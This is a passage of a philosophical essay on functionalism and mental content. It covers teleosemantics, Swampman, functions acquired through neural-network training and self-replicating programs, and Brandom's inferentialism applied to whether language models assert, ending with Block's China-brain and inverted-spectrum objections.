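2. That effect helped to bring about later versions of the mechanism.
3. Producing the effect is the function of the later versions, including those that fail.
4. If the mechanism performs its function by producing inner states that correspond to something in the world, a state is correct when that thing is present and mistaken when it is not.

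The first two steps involve only causes, but the third allows a mechanism to fail. For example, a frog may snap at a lead pellet. Cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and its ancestors survived because such responses led to meals. The pellet produces the same response and tongue flick, but no meal. The frog has made a mistake, although no one designed it and every nerve worked normally.

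Teleosemantics also offers a reply to Kripke. Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which catches a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Someone could invent a rule that gives the same angle at every speed hoverflies have encountered but a different angle at other speeds. Millikan answers that the added exception plays no part in explaining why earlier flies caught their mates. Her answer appeals to the regularity that caused their success, not just to simplicity. This reply works best for mechanisms with a long record of success. Adding large numbers didn't help our ancestors survive, so for "plus" Millikan has to derive the function from more general abilities to learn and to use language.

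### Frogs, toads and Swampman

Where frogs evolved, almost every small dark moving thing was a fly, and flies were food. Selection favoured frogs that snapped at such things, but it is not obvious whether the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. Egan would choose according to what she wanted to explain. Teleosemanticists want the content to be settled by a fact that does not depend on the theorist, but they disagree about which fact settles it.

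Millikan and Neander hold versions of the same theory but disagree about whether the pellet makes the frog's inner state false. Millikan determines what the state represents by looking at the mechanisms that use it. Snapping and swallowing helped ancestral frogs only when what they caught was nourishing, so the state means something like "food here", and the pellet makes it false. Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the state. The frog's eye cannot detect nourishment, so on her account the state represents something small, dark and moving. She supports this with experiments on toads, which will hunt a strip of cardboard if it moves lengthwise, as a worm does. The pellet is all three, so the frog perceives it correctly but eats the wrong thing. The frog can still misperceive on this account, for example when a damaged visual system responds to an object of the wrong size.

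Donald Davidson's Swampman, from *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), raises a different problem. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Since it has no evolutionary history, nothing in it has a function in the teleosemanticist's sense. Its "heart" is not supposed to pump, and it has no beliefs, true or false. Millikan accepts this, and Davidson himself thought the replica would not mean anything or have thoughts.

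Swampman has the same computational organisation as Davidson, so if organisation is all that matters, as computational functionalists hold, he has the same beliefs. A functionalist who takes her standard of correctness from selection has to deny this. She could include a system's history in the role that defines its states, but then two machines running the same program might differ in whether they believe anything. Someone who finds that incredible will want to define function by what a part does for the system now, which again makes it difficult to tell malfunctions from unusual functions.

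### Functions from training

Engineers train a neural network rather than program most of what it does, and training resembles selection in some ways. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 connections, but she can't find the answer in it.

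The network's history is more informative. The programmers gave it millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor. After each attempt, a procedure measured how far the network's output was from the assessor's score and adjusted the connection strengths to reduce the error. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a device for guessing people's political affiliation. It has its present connections because they brought its outputs closer to the assessors' scores, much as hearts exist because they pumped blood.

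Training differs from natural selection because it adjusts a single network rather than acting on a population that reproduces. Dretske's version of teleosemantics can accommodate this difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argues that learning gives an animal's inner states functions within its own lifetime. If a state comes to control movement because of what it indicates, it acquires the function of indicating that. Training seems similar enough to this kind of learning to give a network functions, and a copy of the network would inherit them, as offspring do. A network with identical connections set by rolling dice would have no such functions, so it would be the counterpart of Swampman.

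SmartCredit's function is still as indeterminate as the frog's. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against people from Lucie's district and the network has learned to reproduce their prejudice. Lucie's score is wrong if the network's function is to assess creditworthiness, but right if its function is to match the assessors. The bank intended the first function, but the training procedure rewarded the second. Training can still give the network a function, but the training record may not settle which errors count as the network's own.

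Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can give language models states that are about the world. Such a model first learns to predict missing words in text, and its developers then usually adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. If those judgements favour true answers, an inner state may persist through training because it carries information about the world. It would then have the function of carrying that information and could fail at it. Their argument is stronger for the second stage than for the first, because the first rewards a model for continuing a text containing falsehoods with another falsehood.

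Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are sources of mental content, but thinks it a mistake to conclude that their words mean nothing. He applies to words the idea that Parent took from Millikan. Speakers keep repeating words because they are useful, and a new use of a word gets its function from that history. A model's outputs also depend on this existing language. If a model produces "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence is false by the standards of English, whatever the model's inner states may represent. This makes error easy to explain, but it places the standard of correctness in the language rather than the machine. Grindrod can reply that people also learn most of their words from others. Still, a person who says this about Sydney usually has a false belief as well, and Grindrod's account of words does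 not show that the model has one.

### Is purpose computational?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks computation can account for purpose in general. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he says that rocks are not for anything, whereas kidneys are for filtering urea out of blood. He adds that once we see living systems as computers, we can recognise such functions as computable in Alan Turing's mathematical sense. These functions are also multiply realisable, since cells can make the energy-carrying molecule ATP with or without oxygen. In an interview in PRINT's *Is Artificial Intelligence Truly Artificial?*, he calls "function" and "purpose" computational terms.

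However, the two senses of "function" differ. In mathematics, a function assigns an output to every input. Healthy and diseased kidneys fit different assignments, and neither assignment is a failure. According to Closer to Truth's *Agüera y Arcas's Computational Functionalism*, Agüera y Arcas treats functions as equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. By that test, the diseased kidney has only changed its function. To call it diseased, we have to know which assignment kidneys are supposed to fit, and this is Kripke's question about plus and quus again. Similarly, a list of the jammed drinks machine's inputs and outputs would not show that it is faulty.

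He answers this, but his answer comes from evolution. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Crockett (2025), he points out that breaking a rock in half gives two rocks, while a kidney broken in half no longer works. He then asks how functions could have arisen from nothing and cites an experiment in which, he says, they did.

### Random programs that learned to copy

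Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues reported the experiment in *Computational Life* (2024). They started with 131,072 short programs of 64 random bytes each. The language, called bff, has only a handful of instructions, so the computer skipped most of the bytes as meaningless. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite parts of itself. After each run, it cut the 128 bytes in half and returned both halves to the pool. Nobody scored the programs or rewarded any of them for copying.

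Agüera y Arcas describes some of the runs in the Nautilus essay *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024). At first, each interaction involved only a couple of operations. In one run, fragments of code began to copy themselves imperfectly and overwrite one another after about 2 million interactions. At about 5.6 million, a program appeared that copied all 64 of its bytes, and its descendants took over. Interactions could then involve thousands of operations. The researchers detected such takeovers by compressing the whole pool, which shrinks to a small file once it is full of near-identical programs.

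Self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction, in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They could arise even without random mutation. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although they are possible in it.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, changes the interpretation. The team, which includes Agüera y Arcas, separated the first appearance of a replicator from its takeover. Their test runs a candidate beside random noise, places what it writes beside fresh noise, and repeats this for five generations on nine separate tapes. A candidate passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably. In the original set-up, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested. The team then generated programs at random, without letting them interact.

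| How the programs arose | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Interaction in pairs, as in the original set-up | 5,000,000 |
| All byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Byte frequencies copied from the interacting pool | 1,700,000 |
| Half of all bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Blind sampling finds replicators sooner than interaction does if someone chooses the byte frequencies well. Interaction is necessary only for a replicator to spread. This weakens the Nautilus essay's claim that fragments of code joining together mattered far more than random mutation in producing novelty.

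### Copying and correctness

Agüera y Arcas calls the resulting code "obviously purposive" because an analyst can work out what it does and an unlucky mutation can break it. He told Crockett that selection for purpose exists "right from the beginning", because whatever propagates itself will persist.

On the selection account of function, this dates the purpose slightly too early. Like Swampman, a first replicator that appears by random sampling has no ancestors that copied themselves, so its copying loop is not there because of what earlier loops did. Each of its descendants, however, contains the loop only because earlier loops copied successfully. If a mutation breaks the loop in one of them, the program has failed to do what its loop is for. Elena Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, argues that human goals underlie the autonomous behaviour of artificial life in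 a way that they do not underlie that of living things. This fits SmartCredit better than it fits the pool, because the researchers chose a language in which copying was easy but did not choose which programs would survive.

Persistence alone would not provide even this much of a standard. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, includes the maxim "whatever persists exists". A granite boulder persists without trying to, and a program does not make an error just by vanishing from the pool. The history of copying introduces a standard, and that standard can change. If a mutant leaves out some of its parent's bytes and spreads faster as a result, it is a bad copy by its parent's standard, but its descendants will be good copies when they leave out the same bytes.

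The standard also concerns whether a mechanism works properly, not truth. A broken copying loop malfunctions, as a weak heart does, but it doesn't represent anything falsely. To misrepresent something, the program would need a state that stands for something else, and nothing in the experiment requires one.

The same chapter describes a better candidate, a bacterium looking for food. It is too small to compare one side of its body with the other, so it keeps a running average of how often food molecules dock with its receptors. When the average falls, the bacterium tumbles more often and sets off in a new direction. Even where food is plentiful, few molecules may dock for a moment by chance, and the bacterium will then turn away from the food. If the average has the function of matching the concentration of food, it is inaccurate in this case, even though the mechanism is working as well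 as such a mechanism can. The bacterium therefore has something closer to a false belief than the replicators have, although biologists still have to decide whether the average represents the concentration of food, the chance of another meal or just the recent count.

### Does content imply an "ought"?

Kripke held that the relation between meaning and future use is normative. If the woman means plus, then she should answer 125, whatever she will actually answer. Some philosophers who agree that beliefs have content deny that content implies any such "should".

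In *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), Anandi Hattiangadi starts from a point both sides accept, that if "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to an animal if and only if the animal is a horse. But "applies correctly" may only mean "is true of", and a further step is needed to show that anyone ought to do anything. Nobody could obey a rule to call something a horse if and only if it is one, because there are too many horses. Suppose instead that a speaker ought to call something a horse *only if* it is one. Then a woman who tells a horse thief that the stable contains only cows breaks the matching rule for "cow", although lying may be what she ought to do. Hattiangadi concludes that such obligations come from honesty or the wish to be understood, not from meaning. Her opponents can reply that an obligation may exist even when a stronger one overrides it, but they then need a reason to think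 it exists that doesn't depend on honesty or the needs of communication.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss extend the attack to thought in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). Many philosophers hold that one ought to believe something only if it is true, but Glüer and Wikforss object that this rule cannot guide anyone. To apply it to the belief that it is raining, a man must first find out whether it is raining, and by then he already has a belief about it. Even if the rule were sound, it would apply to believing, not to content. If he merely imagines that it is raining, his thought has the same content, but he does nothing wrong if the sky is clear.

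If they are right, a functionalist can answer the objection from correctness by explaining how an inner state comes to have conditions under which it is true. She does not also have to find an "ought" among the causes. The explanation is still hard to give, because the finiteness of dispositions and the disjunction problem are obstacles to it whether or not anyone is obliged to believe what is true. Teleosemantics also becomes easier to defend, because it does not have to answer the common complaint that natural selection cannot create real obligations.

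Glüer and Wikforss also reject the idea that a thought gets its content from rules of reasoning that govern the thinker. If she follows a rule because she understands what it requires, she already has a state with content, which needs a further rule to give it that content. If she merely behaves as the rule requires, the rule doesn't help explain what she thinks. A normative functionalist has to explain how a rule can bind a thinker without either result.

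## Sapience as giving and asking for reasons

Sellars used clocks to explain how a rule can apply to something that can't understand it. A church clock ought to strike on the hour. This rule about how the clock ought to *be* implies another about what someone ought to *do*, namely that a clockmaker should repair a clock that strikes late. Sellars thought children learn to speak in a similar way. A small child ought to say "red" when asked the colour of a ripe tomato, and ought not to call the tomato green as well. She doesn't know these rules, but her parents do, and they correct her until she speaks as they require. Later she corrects other children.

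A normative functionalist can use this to answer Glüer and Wikforss. A rule can shape what the child says before she understands it, and it still helps to explain her behaviour because her parents acted on it. The answer is incomplete, since her parents learned from their own parents and the first speakers had nobody to train them. We also need to know what the child eventually learns that a clock never does.

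### The space of reasons

According to Sellars, a person who knows something has learned to justify what she says. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he claimed that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims and ask others to do the same, rather than describing what is going on inside her. A thermometer may register the temperature of a room more reliably than a woman there could guess it, but only the woman can explain why she thinks it is 20 degrees, or conclude that the butter on the table will soften.

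Brandom gives the example of a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap* that a person who says this is committed to the thing being coloured and is not entitled to add that it is green. The parrot has no such commitments, so Brandom treats it as a measuring instrument. In another of his examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't understand what he has said, because he is not about to grab his favourite toy and run.

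Brandom thinks of a conversation as a game in which each speaker keeps score of what the others have claimed. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a *commitment* to it and to whatever follows from it. She has an *entitlement* to the claim if she can defend it, or if nobody has a good reason to challenge it. Two claims are *incompatible* if a commitment to one takes away the entitlement to the other. Brandom (2018) holds that to understand an utterance is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

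Suppose Ana and Ben are looking at a metal bracket, and Ben keeps score of what Ana claims.

| Move | Ana's commitments | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that the bracket is solid copper | It is copper; it conducts electricity; it is not steel | Yes, because Ben has no reason to doubt her |
| Ben shows her that a magnet sticks to it | The same as before | Not until she answers him |
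| Ana agrees that the magnet sticks but repeats her claim | The same as before, and also that a magnet sticks to it | No, because magnets do not stick to copper |
| Ana withdraws her claim and suggests copper-plated steel | It is steel with a copper coating; it conducts electricity; a magnet sticks to it | Yes, because the magnet is evidence for steel |

A solid copper bracket cannot hold a magnet. Ana can *claim* that this bracket is solid copper and holds a magnet, but she ought not to. When she changes her mind and decides the bracket is steel, she is still committed to its conducting electricity, though for a new reason, since steel conducts too. Ben therefore has to work out what else her withdrawal affects, rather than just cross out one line of the score.

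Different people may also keep different scores. If Ben knows that the bracket is touching a live wire, he will count Ana as committed to its being live, although she doesn't realize it. No score is official, and speakers can argue about what someone is really committed to.

Scorekeeping lets Brandom explain belief without starting from it. Where others would say that Ana believes the bracket is copper, he can start with her commitment to that claim. But this replaces intentional vocabulary with normative vocabulary, and a computational functionalist needs to know whether a machine could give and ask for reasons.

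### Long division and the ability to talk

In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) calls functionalism a more promising account of sapience, which includes beliefs, than of sentience, which includes pains. He compares "belief" with "valve", a word for a role that physically different things can play.

The usual argument for artificial intelligence is that thinking consists in manipulating symbols by rules, which computers can do. Brandom points out that a program can also manipulate symbols to simulate a forest fire, and nobody confuses this with a fire. Anyone who holds that simulated thinking is real thinking must therefore defend a controversial theory of thought. Brandom prefers to leave symbols aside and ask whether the ability to use a language breaks down into simpler abilities. He restates the thesis of artificial intelligence as the claim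 that there is a set of abilities for which both of these conditions hold:

1. An algorithm can combine them into the ability to use a language.
2. Something that has no language could have each of them.

He uses "language" to mean one that people could speak even if they spoke no other. Fortran doesn't qualify, because a community could not speak only Fortran. The thesis requires that the simpler abilities be available without language. Otherwise it would be trivial, because someone could list the ability to talk as its own only component.

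Long division meets the corresponding conditions. To divide 952 by 7, a pupil finds the largest multiple of 7 that is no greater than 9, which is 1 × 7, and subtracts it to get 2. She brings down the 5 to make 25, subtracts 3 × 7 and gets 4. She brings down the 2 to make 42, which is exactly 6 × 7, so the answer is 136. Apart from following instructions about what to do next, she has only multiplied and subtracted, and people can learn to do both before they can divide. Brandom doubts that wiggling a finger breaks down in this way, because one doesn't do it by doing something else. Whether riding a bicycle breaks down in this way is an empirical question.

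If the thesis is true, we could specify, without using intentional or semantic words, what a system has to do to count as saying something. This specification would show what entitles us to describe a system as a believer, which may be all a functionalist needs, even though it would not translate "believes" into other terms.

### Fridgeons

Brandom argues against the thesis, though he doesn't claim his argument is conclusive. His argument concerns the ability to update one's beliefs, which every speaker needs. Someone who had no idea what else would change if she accepted a claim would not understand the claim at all.

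Updating is difficult because almost anything might be relevant. Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and the floor acquires the property of consisting of fridgeons. Similarly, a death in Utah may give you the property of having the same eye colour as the oldest person in Provo. A speaker who had to check all her beliefs against each such change would never finish. But she can't have a list of properties that never matter. Whether the floor consists of fridgeons matters if someone wants to know whether the milk in Fodor's fridge is still cold. She must be able to tell which properties are irrelevant to each inference and ignore them.

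The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anything that can talk can form an unlimited number of such properties, so it must be able to ignore most of them in any given inference.
2. Nothing can ignore what it is unable to attend to.
3. Only something with a language can attend to fridgeons, so only something with a language can ignore them.
4. There is therefore no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of the abilities of creatures without language.

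The last step is the weakest, because the fact that only speakers can ignore fridgeons shows that the finished ability requires language, but not that its components do. Similarly, only someone who is dividing needs to decide what to do with a remainder, but she decides by comparing and subtracting, neither of which requires division. Brandom partly anticipates this objection in a footnote. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an algorithm might let a system form predicates such as "fridgeon", but replies that we still have no idea how the system could tell which ones are relevant to each inference. This is a reasonable challenge, but it depends on what we know how to build, so a working system could overturn it.

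### What training changes

Brandom considers the objection that his argument may prove too much, since babies cannot talk yet learn to, as our ancestors once did. He answers that algorithms are not the only way to get from one ability to another. People who can draw horses may be able to learn to draw a friend's face, even if no set of basic skills and instructions adds up to drawing a face. In training, the trainer presents something, the pupil responds, the trainer reacts, and the pupil becomes disposed to respond differently next time. Whether this works depends on contingent facts about the pupil's biology and history, so only experience can show that it does.

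Training can follow an algorithm even if the resulting skill does not. Brandom reports that teachers have a complete procedure for teaching addition to pupils who can count. Each pupil does an exercise and takes a test, and the result determines her next exercise. Brandom had heard that no such procedure exists for subtraction.

Neural networks learn by a similar loop of response and correction, but once training has ended, running a network is just a very long series of multiplications, additions and other elementary operations, plus, in a language model, a random choice among likely next words. A device with no language can do any of these things. If a trained network could really talk, an algorithm would have built that ability out of abilities that need no language, and the thesis Brandom doubts would be true. Training would only be how engineers found the algorithm. Brandom can appeal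 to training to explain how children learn to talk, but he cannot use it to distinguish talking machines from algorithms.

He might reply that a list of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand how the network sorts relevant from irrelevant. That is true, but his two conditions require only that a decomposition exist, not that it help anyone understand the sorting. He could also say that the multiplications are not things the network itself does, just as the firing of a neuron is not something a person does. The question would then be what counts as an agent's own ability, and this reply would apply to a hand-written program as much as to a trained network.

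The remaining option is to deny that any network talks. This is hard for Brandom to do because he accepts Turing's test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human speaker. He sees no point in denying that something really talks if it is indistinguishable from other speakers, however long or wide-ranging the conversation.

### A community of automata

Negarestani tries to build up an ability to use concepts instead of breaking one down. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he imagines a rudimentary automaton and asks what it would need to have a mind like ours. At first it can sense and remember things, so it can distinguish one object from another and register that one event came after another. But it cannot judge that anything is the case. It needs a language to do that, and so it needs other automata to interact with.

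Sellars distinguished three kinds of move that give words their roles. An automaton might see smoke and produce the sound for smoke, go from that sound to the one for fire, and respond to the sound for fire by moving away. If the members of a community regulate one another's moves, the sounds are no longer mere signals like a parrot's squawk. An essay published by Glass Bead builds a functionalist theory of mind on the same sources and describes sapience as binding together perception, inference and action.

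It is debatable whether concepts require all three kinds of move. Simonelli (2023) distinguishes theories that include rules linking sentences to perception and action from "hyper-inferentialist" theories, which admit only rules linking sentences to other sentences (*How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*). Philosophers usually place Brandom in the first group. If the hyper-inferentialists are right, a system without sensors or limbs could have concepts, as long as it followed the right rules for moving from one sentence to another.

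Chukhrov's objection to Negarestani's earlier work is harder to apply to this account. The community of automata is a small version of the machine civilisation that Ilyenkov thought artificial thought would require, so she cannot easily object that it leaves out society. She could still say that mutual regulation among automata is just another algorithm. Bakker would probably go further and treat "correction" as another of our shortcuts, which helps us predict a complicated system but doesn't refer to anything in it.

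A more specific difficulty is that no automaton in the community has been trained by anyone who already follows rules. If one of them makes the fire sound when there is no fire, another might respond with a loud buzz that makes the first less likely to do so again. It is unclear whether the buzz is a correction or only a cause of different behaviour. Negarestani needs to explain how correcting differs from causing, but he doesn't need to identify the first correction. Historians can likewise explain how Italian differs from Latin without identifying the first person who spoke Italian. One plausible suggestion is that a correction can itself be challenged. If the automata can buzz at a buzz that came at the wrong time, and adjust their later responses to both sounds and buzzes, they are at least beginning to keep score.

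### Answering for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's account to argue that no machine can assert anything. Asserting a claim means taking responsibility for it, and most writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence agree that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. If so, machines cannot be responsible for what they "say" either, and their outputs are not assertions. On this view, a chatbot that produces true sentences about copper is like the parrot, even if it also produces the sentences that follow from them.

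They have their own explanation of why machines cannot be responsible. We can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to think of her as feeling remorse and as a fit object of punishment. We tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face and tone of voice, and we have no idea what it would be for something like a filing cabinet to feel either. They say their argument does not depend on this explanation, only on the conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

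So when people rely on a machine, someone has to vouch for it. If a hospital's program marks a scan as showing a tumour and a radiologist tells the patient that he has one, the claim is hers. If it turns out to be false, "the machine said so" may excuse her but doesn't justify what she told him. The person who has to answer for the output may be unable to check it, a problem Sparrow and Flenady call a "testimony gap". They compare the standards for vouching to the common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions but may also overturn them. A community can decide who has the training and record of sound judgement to vouch for a machine, but it may later find that its trust was misplaced.

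Their description of how people rely on machines is convincing, but it does not establish that machines cannot assert. It confuses two kinds of responsibility. A man who never feels remorse can still make claims, and his listeners can still ask him for evidence and stop believing him if he has none. When Ana sticks to her claim about copper, she loses her entitlement to it, and Ben doesn't need to see remorse in her face to impose that penalty. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that such a penalty means nothing to a machine, which has no standing to lose. This is a better reason for their conclusion than the lack of an expressive face, but it might not hold for future machines. It applies clearly to a chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations, and less clearly to a system with a lasting record that affects whether people consult it.

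They also note that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light, and they take this to count against its having the concept of red. But a driverless car does stop at red lights, and an engineer could connect a language model to one. The combined system would make practical moves as well as verbal ones, so ChatGPT's limitation cannot show that machines in general lack concepts.

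### Feedback as a sanction

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, also draw on Brandom, but to defend a more favourable view of language models. They find his theory attractive because it explains meaning by the norms of a practice, so we need not first decide whether the speaker has intentions or consciousness. They think the models take part in such a practice through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

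In this stage, people compare several answers to the same question and rank them. Engineers then train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. For a preferred answer with score *r*₁ and a rejected answer with score *r*₂, its error is

−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the reward model gives a score of 2 to the preferred answer and 0 to the rejected one, its error is about 0.13. If it swaps the scores, its error is about 2.13. Training reduces this error over many comparisons. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

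Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, one that marks an output as something the model ought not to have produced. On their view, the model's sentences are correct because of the feedback it shares with its human partners, not because they match the world. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training data, the model would probably produce the second sentence, and it could not check the claim by looking at an apple.

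The example also shows that if correctness is whatever the feedback rewards, a model whose raters all prefer "Apples are rainbow-colored" is correct to produce it. SmartCredit's prejudiced assessors raised the same problem. Brandom insists on the difference between what people do and what is correct, and a theory that reduces correctness to behavior eliminates the norm it was meant to explain. Arai and Tsugawa reply that people inside a practice follow its norms, whereas an observer outside it sees only their dispositions. This may be a good account of human communities, but it applies to a language model only if the model is inside the practice, which is the point in dispute. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether the models use concepts in reasoning and so count as sapient.

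*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) presses a related objection, drawing on the British philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who learned to sort chess positions into wins and non-wins without realising that players try to win would not understand what winning is. The paper argues that truth is similar, because a speaker who understands it is usually motivated to avoid sentences she judges false. Inferentialists accept that inferential role fixes truth conditions, so on their view a system that has mastered inferential roles should understand truth. But a system that is blind to the way truth regulates assertion doesn't understand it. Defenders of language models can answer that feedback penalises many false sentences. But it penalises them because raters dislike them, and raters sometimes prefer a false sentence to a true one.

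### Simulated assertion

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, reaches a conclusion close to Sparrow and Flenady's, arguing from rules instead of responsibility. The commentary discusses a paper titled "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", but Sambrotta does not name the paper's author or list it among the references. By Sambrotta's account, the paper argues that language models only conform to patterns that resemble rules. They learn which words tend to follow which, which is different from learning which claims follow from which others. Feedback from raters does not help, because correcting a speaker means treating her as having taken on a commitment, and engineers who adjust a network do not treat it this way.

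Sambrotta considers several ways of classifying what chatbots produce:

- *Proxy assertion.* The chatbot speaks for someone else, as a spokesman does. Sambrotta replies that there is usually no identifiable person or organisation on whose behalf it speaks.
- *Proto-assertion.* The chatbot is partly able to assert, like a child who is learning to talk. He replies that a child is partly sensitive to norms of inference, whereas a chatbot responds to statistical norms of a different kind.
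- *Make-believe.* Users treat the output as if a responsible speaker had produced it, much as children treat a doll as a baby.

Sambrotta prefers a view close to the last of these, on which the outputs are simulations of assertion, and he proposes calling them "degenerate speech acts". In speech-act theory, an utterance can have the right form and still fail because some condition for its success is missing. For example, an actor who says "I do" on stage does not get married. According to Sambrotta, the chatbot's outputs lack an agent who can take on the commitment.

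The reply to proxy assertion does not cover every case. If an airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, passengers can reasonably take the chatbot's answers as the airline's. But the airline, not the chatbot, would be making the assertion.

Sambrotta draws too sharp a contrast between statistics and inference. People write "so it conducts electricity" after "it is copper" far more often than they write "so it is edible", because the first follows and the second doesn't. A system that predicts text well will therefore pick up many relations of inference. That training rewards prediction doesn't settle what a trained model responds to. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people respond to much besides how many descendants they will have. Sambrotta can reply that tracking an inference differs from treating it as *correct*.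 But Kripke's sceptic would ask what treating an inference as correct consists in for people, since no amount of past behaviour settles that for them either.

Sambrotta also maintains that behaviour indistinguishable from a competent speaker's would not be enough for understanding. He takes the distinction between following a rule and conforming to a pattern from Brandom, but disagrees here with Brandom's lecture. If he is right, something other than performance must explain why human speakers have commitments, and he says it is their standing in a social practice. But people give one another that standing by keeping score of commitments, so he needs a reason why they could not give it to a machine. He would presumably say that a machine cannot reciprocate.

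This makes reciprocity the most promising ground for denying that present chatbots make assertions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that algorithms that don't keep score themselves can still produce outputs that prompt people to keep score. If a chatbot took Ana's place in the conversation about the bracket, Ben could fill in the same table. It is unclear whether anything in the chatbot would correspond to a score of Ben's own claims. The chatbot might well point out that two of his claims were incompatible, so it is not obvious from the conversation alone that it lacks such a score.

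Researchers have begun to look for evidence that is easier to test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of "epistemic stability" based on what a claim commits a speaker to. For example, a model that produces "Paris is the capital of France" should not then deny that Paris is in France. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also wants to move the debate from reference to commitment and accountability, because a model's words may refer to the right things while its claims about them are false or unstable. Such stability would not prove that a model has commitments, since a well-edited encyclopedia is stable too, but a model that lacked it would have trouble giving and asking for reasons.

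Withdrawing a claim is a more demanding test, because it requires the speaker to change as well as be consistent. Muhammad tried this with a language model by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with a premise of an explanation it had produced. The system stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but Muhammad judged that it did not clearly take responsibility for its withdrawals. This is slight evidence, since people also say "fair point" and carry on as before. A real withdrawal affects what the speaker does afterwards. Having given up her claim, Ana should stop relying on it when she orders replacement brackets the next day, and Ben may reproach her if she does not. A chatbot that kept to its withdrawals across conversations, in both words and actions, would be much harder to dismiss as a simulation.

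## Whether a functional description leaves out feeling

A functionalist could explain belief and reasoning completely and still have no account of feeling. A chatbot might withdraw a claim and keep to that withdrawal for years without feeling anything, and a newborn baby feels pain long before it can withdraw a claim. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a cut or the look of a ripe tomato, *qualia*. To show that a functional description leaves qualia out, an objector needs a system that has our functional organisation but feels nothing, or feels something different from what we feel.

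### The nation of China

Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on a notice board shows the current state. One man's only job might be to wait until the card reads "G" and lamp 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to "M". Together the men follow the enormous table that describes you, much as the drinks machine follows its small one. In the larger version, a billion people in China do this work by radio for an hour, and satellites display the current state to everyone.

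If a headache is a state in such a table, the whole system has a headache whenever it is in that state. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the system, and anyone who shares that doubt must also doubt functionalism.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing feels pain if its parts are themselves organised like things that feel pain. Block replies by imagining a region of space where tiny people fly ships that behave exactly like our electrons and protons. A colonist who ate the local food for a few years would end up made of these ships, but Block sees no reason to think that she would stop feeling pain. Her synapses would work as before, whereas the hollow head has none.

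A better reply is that a brain also seems an unlikely place for feeling. Block answers that we know we have brains and feel, so we can ignore how odd this seems in our own case. We have no such knowledge about the crowd. Its groans are also poor evidence of pain, because engineers designed it to groan whenever you would.

This shows that we have no reason to credit the crowd with feeling, but it doesn't show that the crowd feels nothing. Block relies on a burden-of-proof rule that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless something else supports the doctrine or the consequence. So the functionalist needs an independent argument for one of them.

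### The inverted spectrum

In Block's other example, one of two identical twins has colour-inverting lenses put in her eyes at birth. Both learn to call grass green and fire hydrants red. Block suggests that by age 21 they are functionally equivalent, but that grass may look to one the way hydrants look to the other. If so, their shared functional organisation doesn't determine what they experience.

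A functionalist can reply that the twins differ inside. The nerve signals that lead one twin to say "red" lead the other to say "green", so the twins are equivalent only if we ignore what happens between the eye and the mouth. The objector then needs a case in which the inner organisation is also the same.

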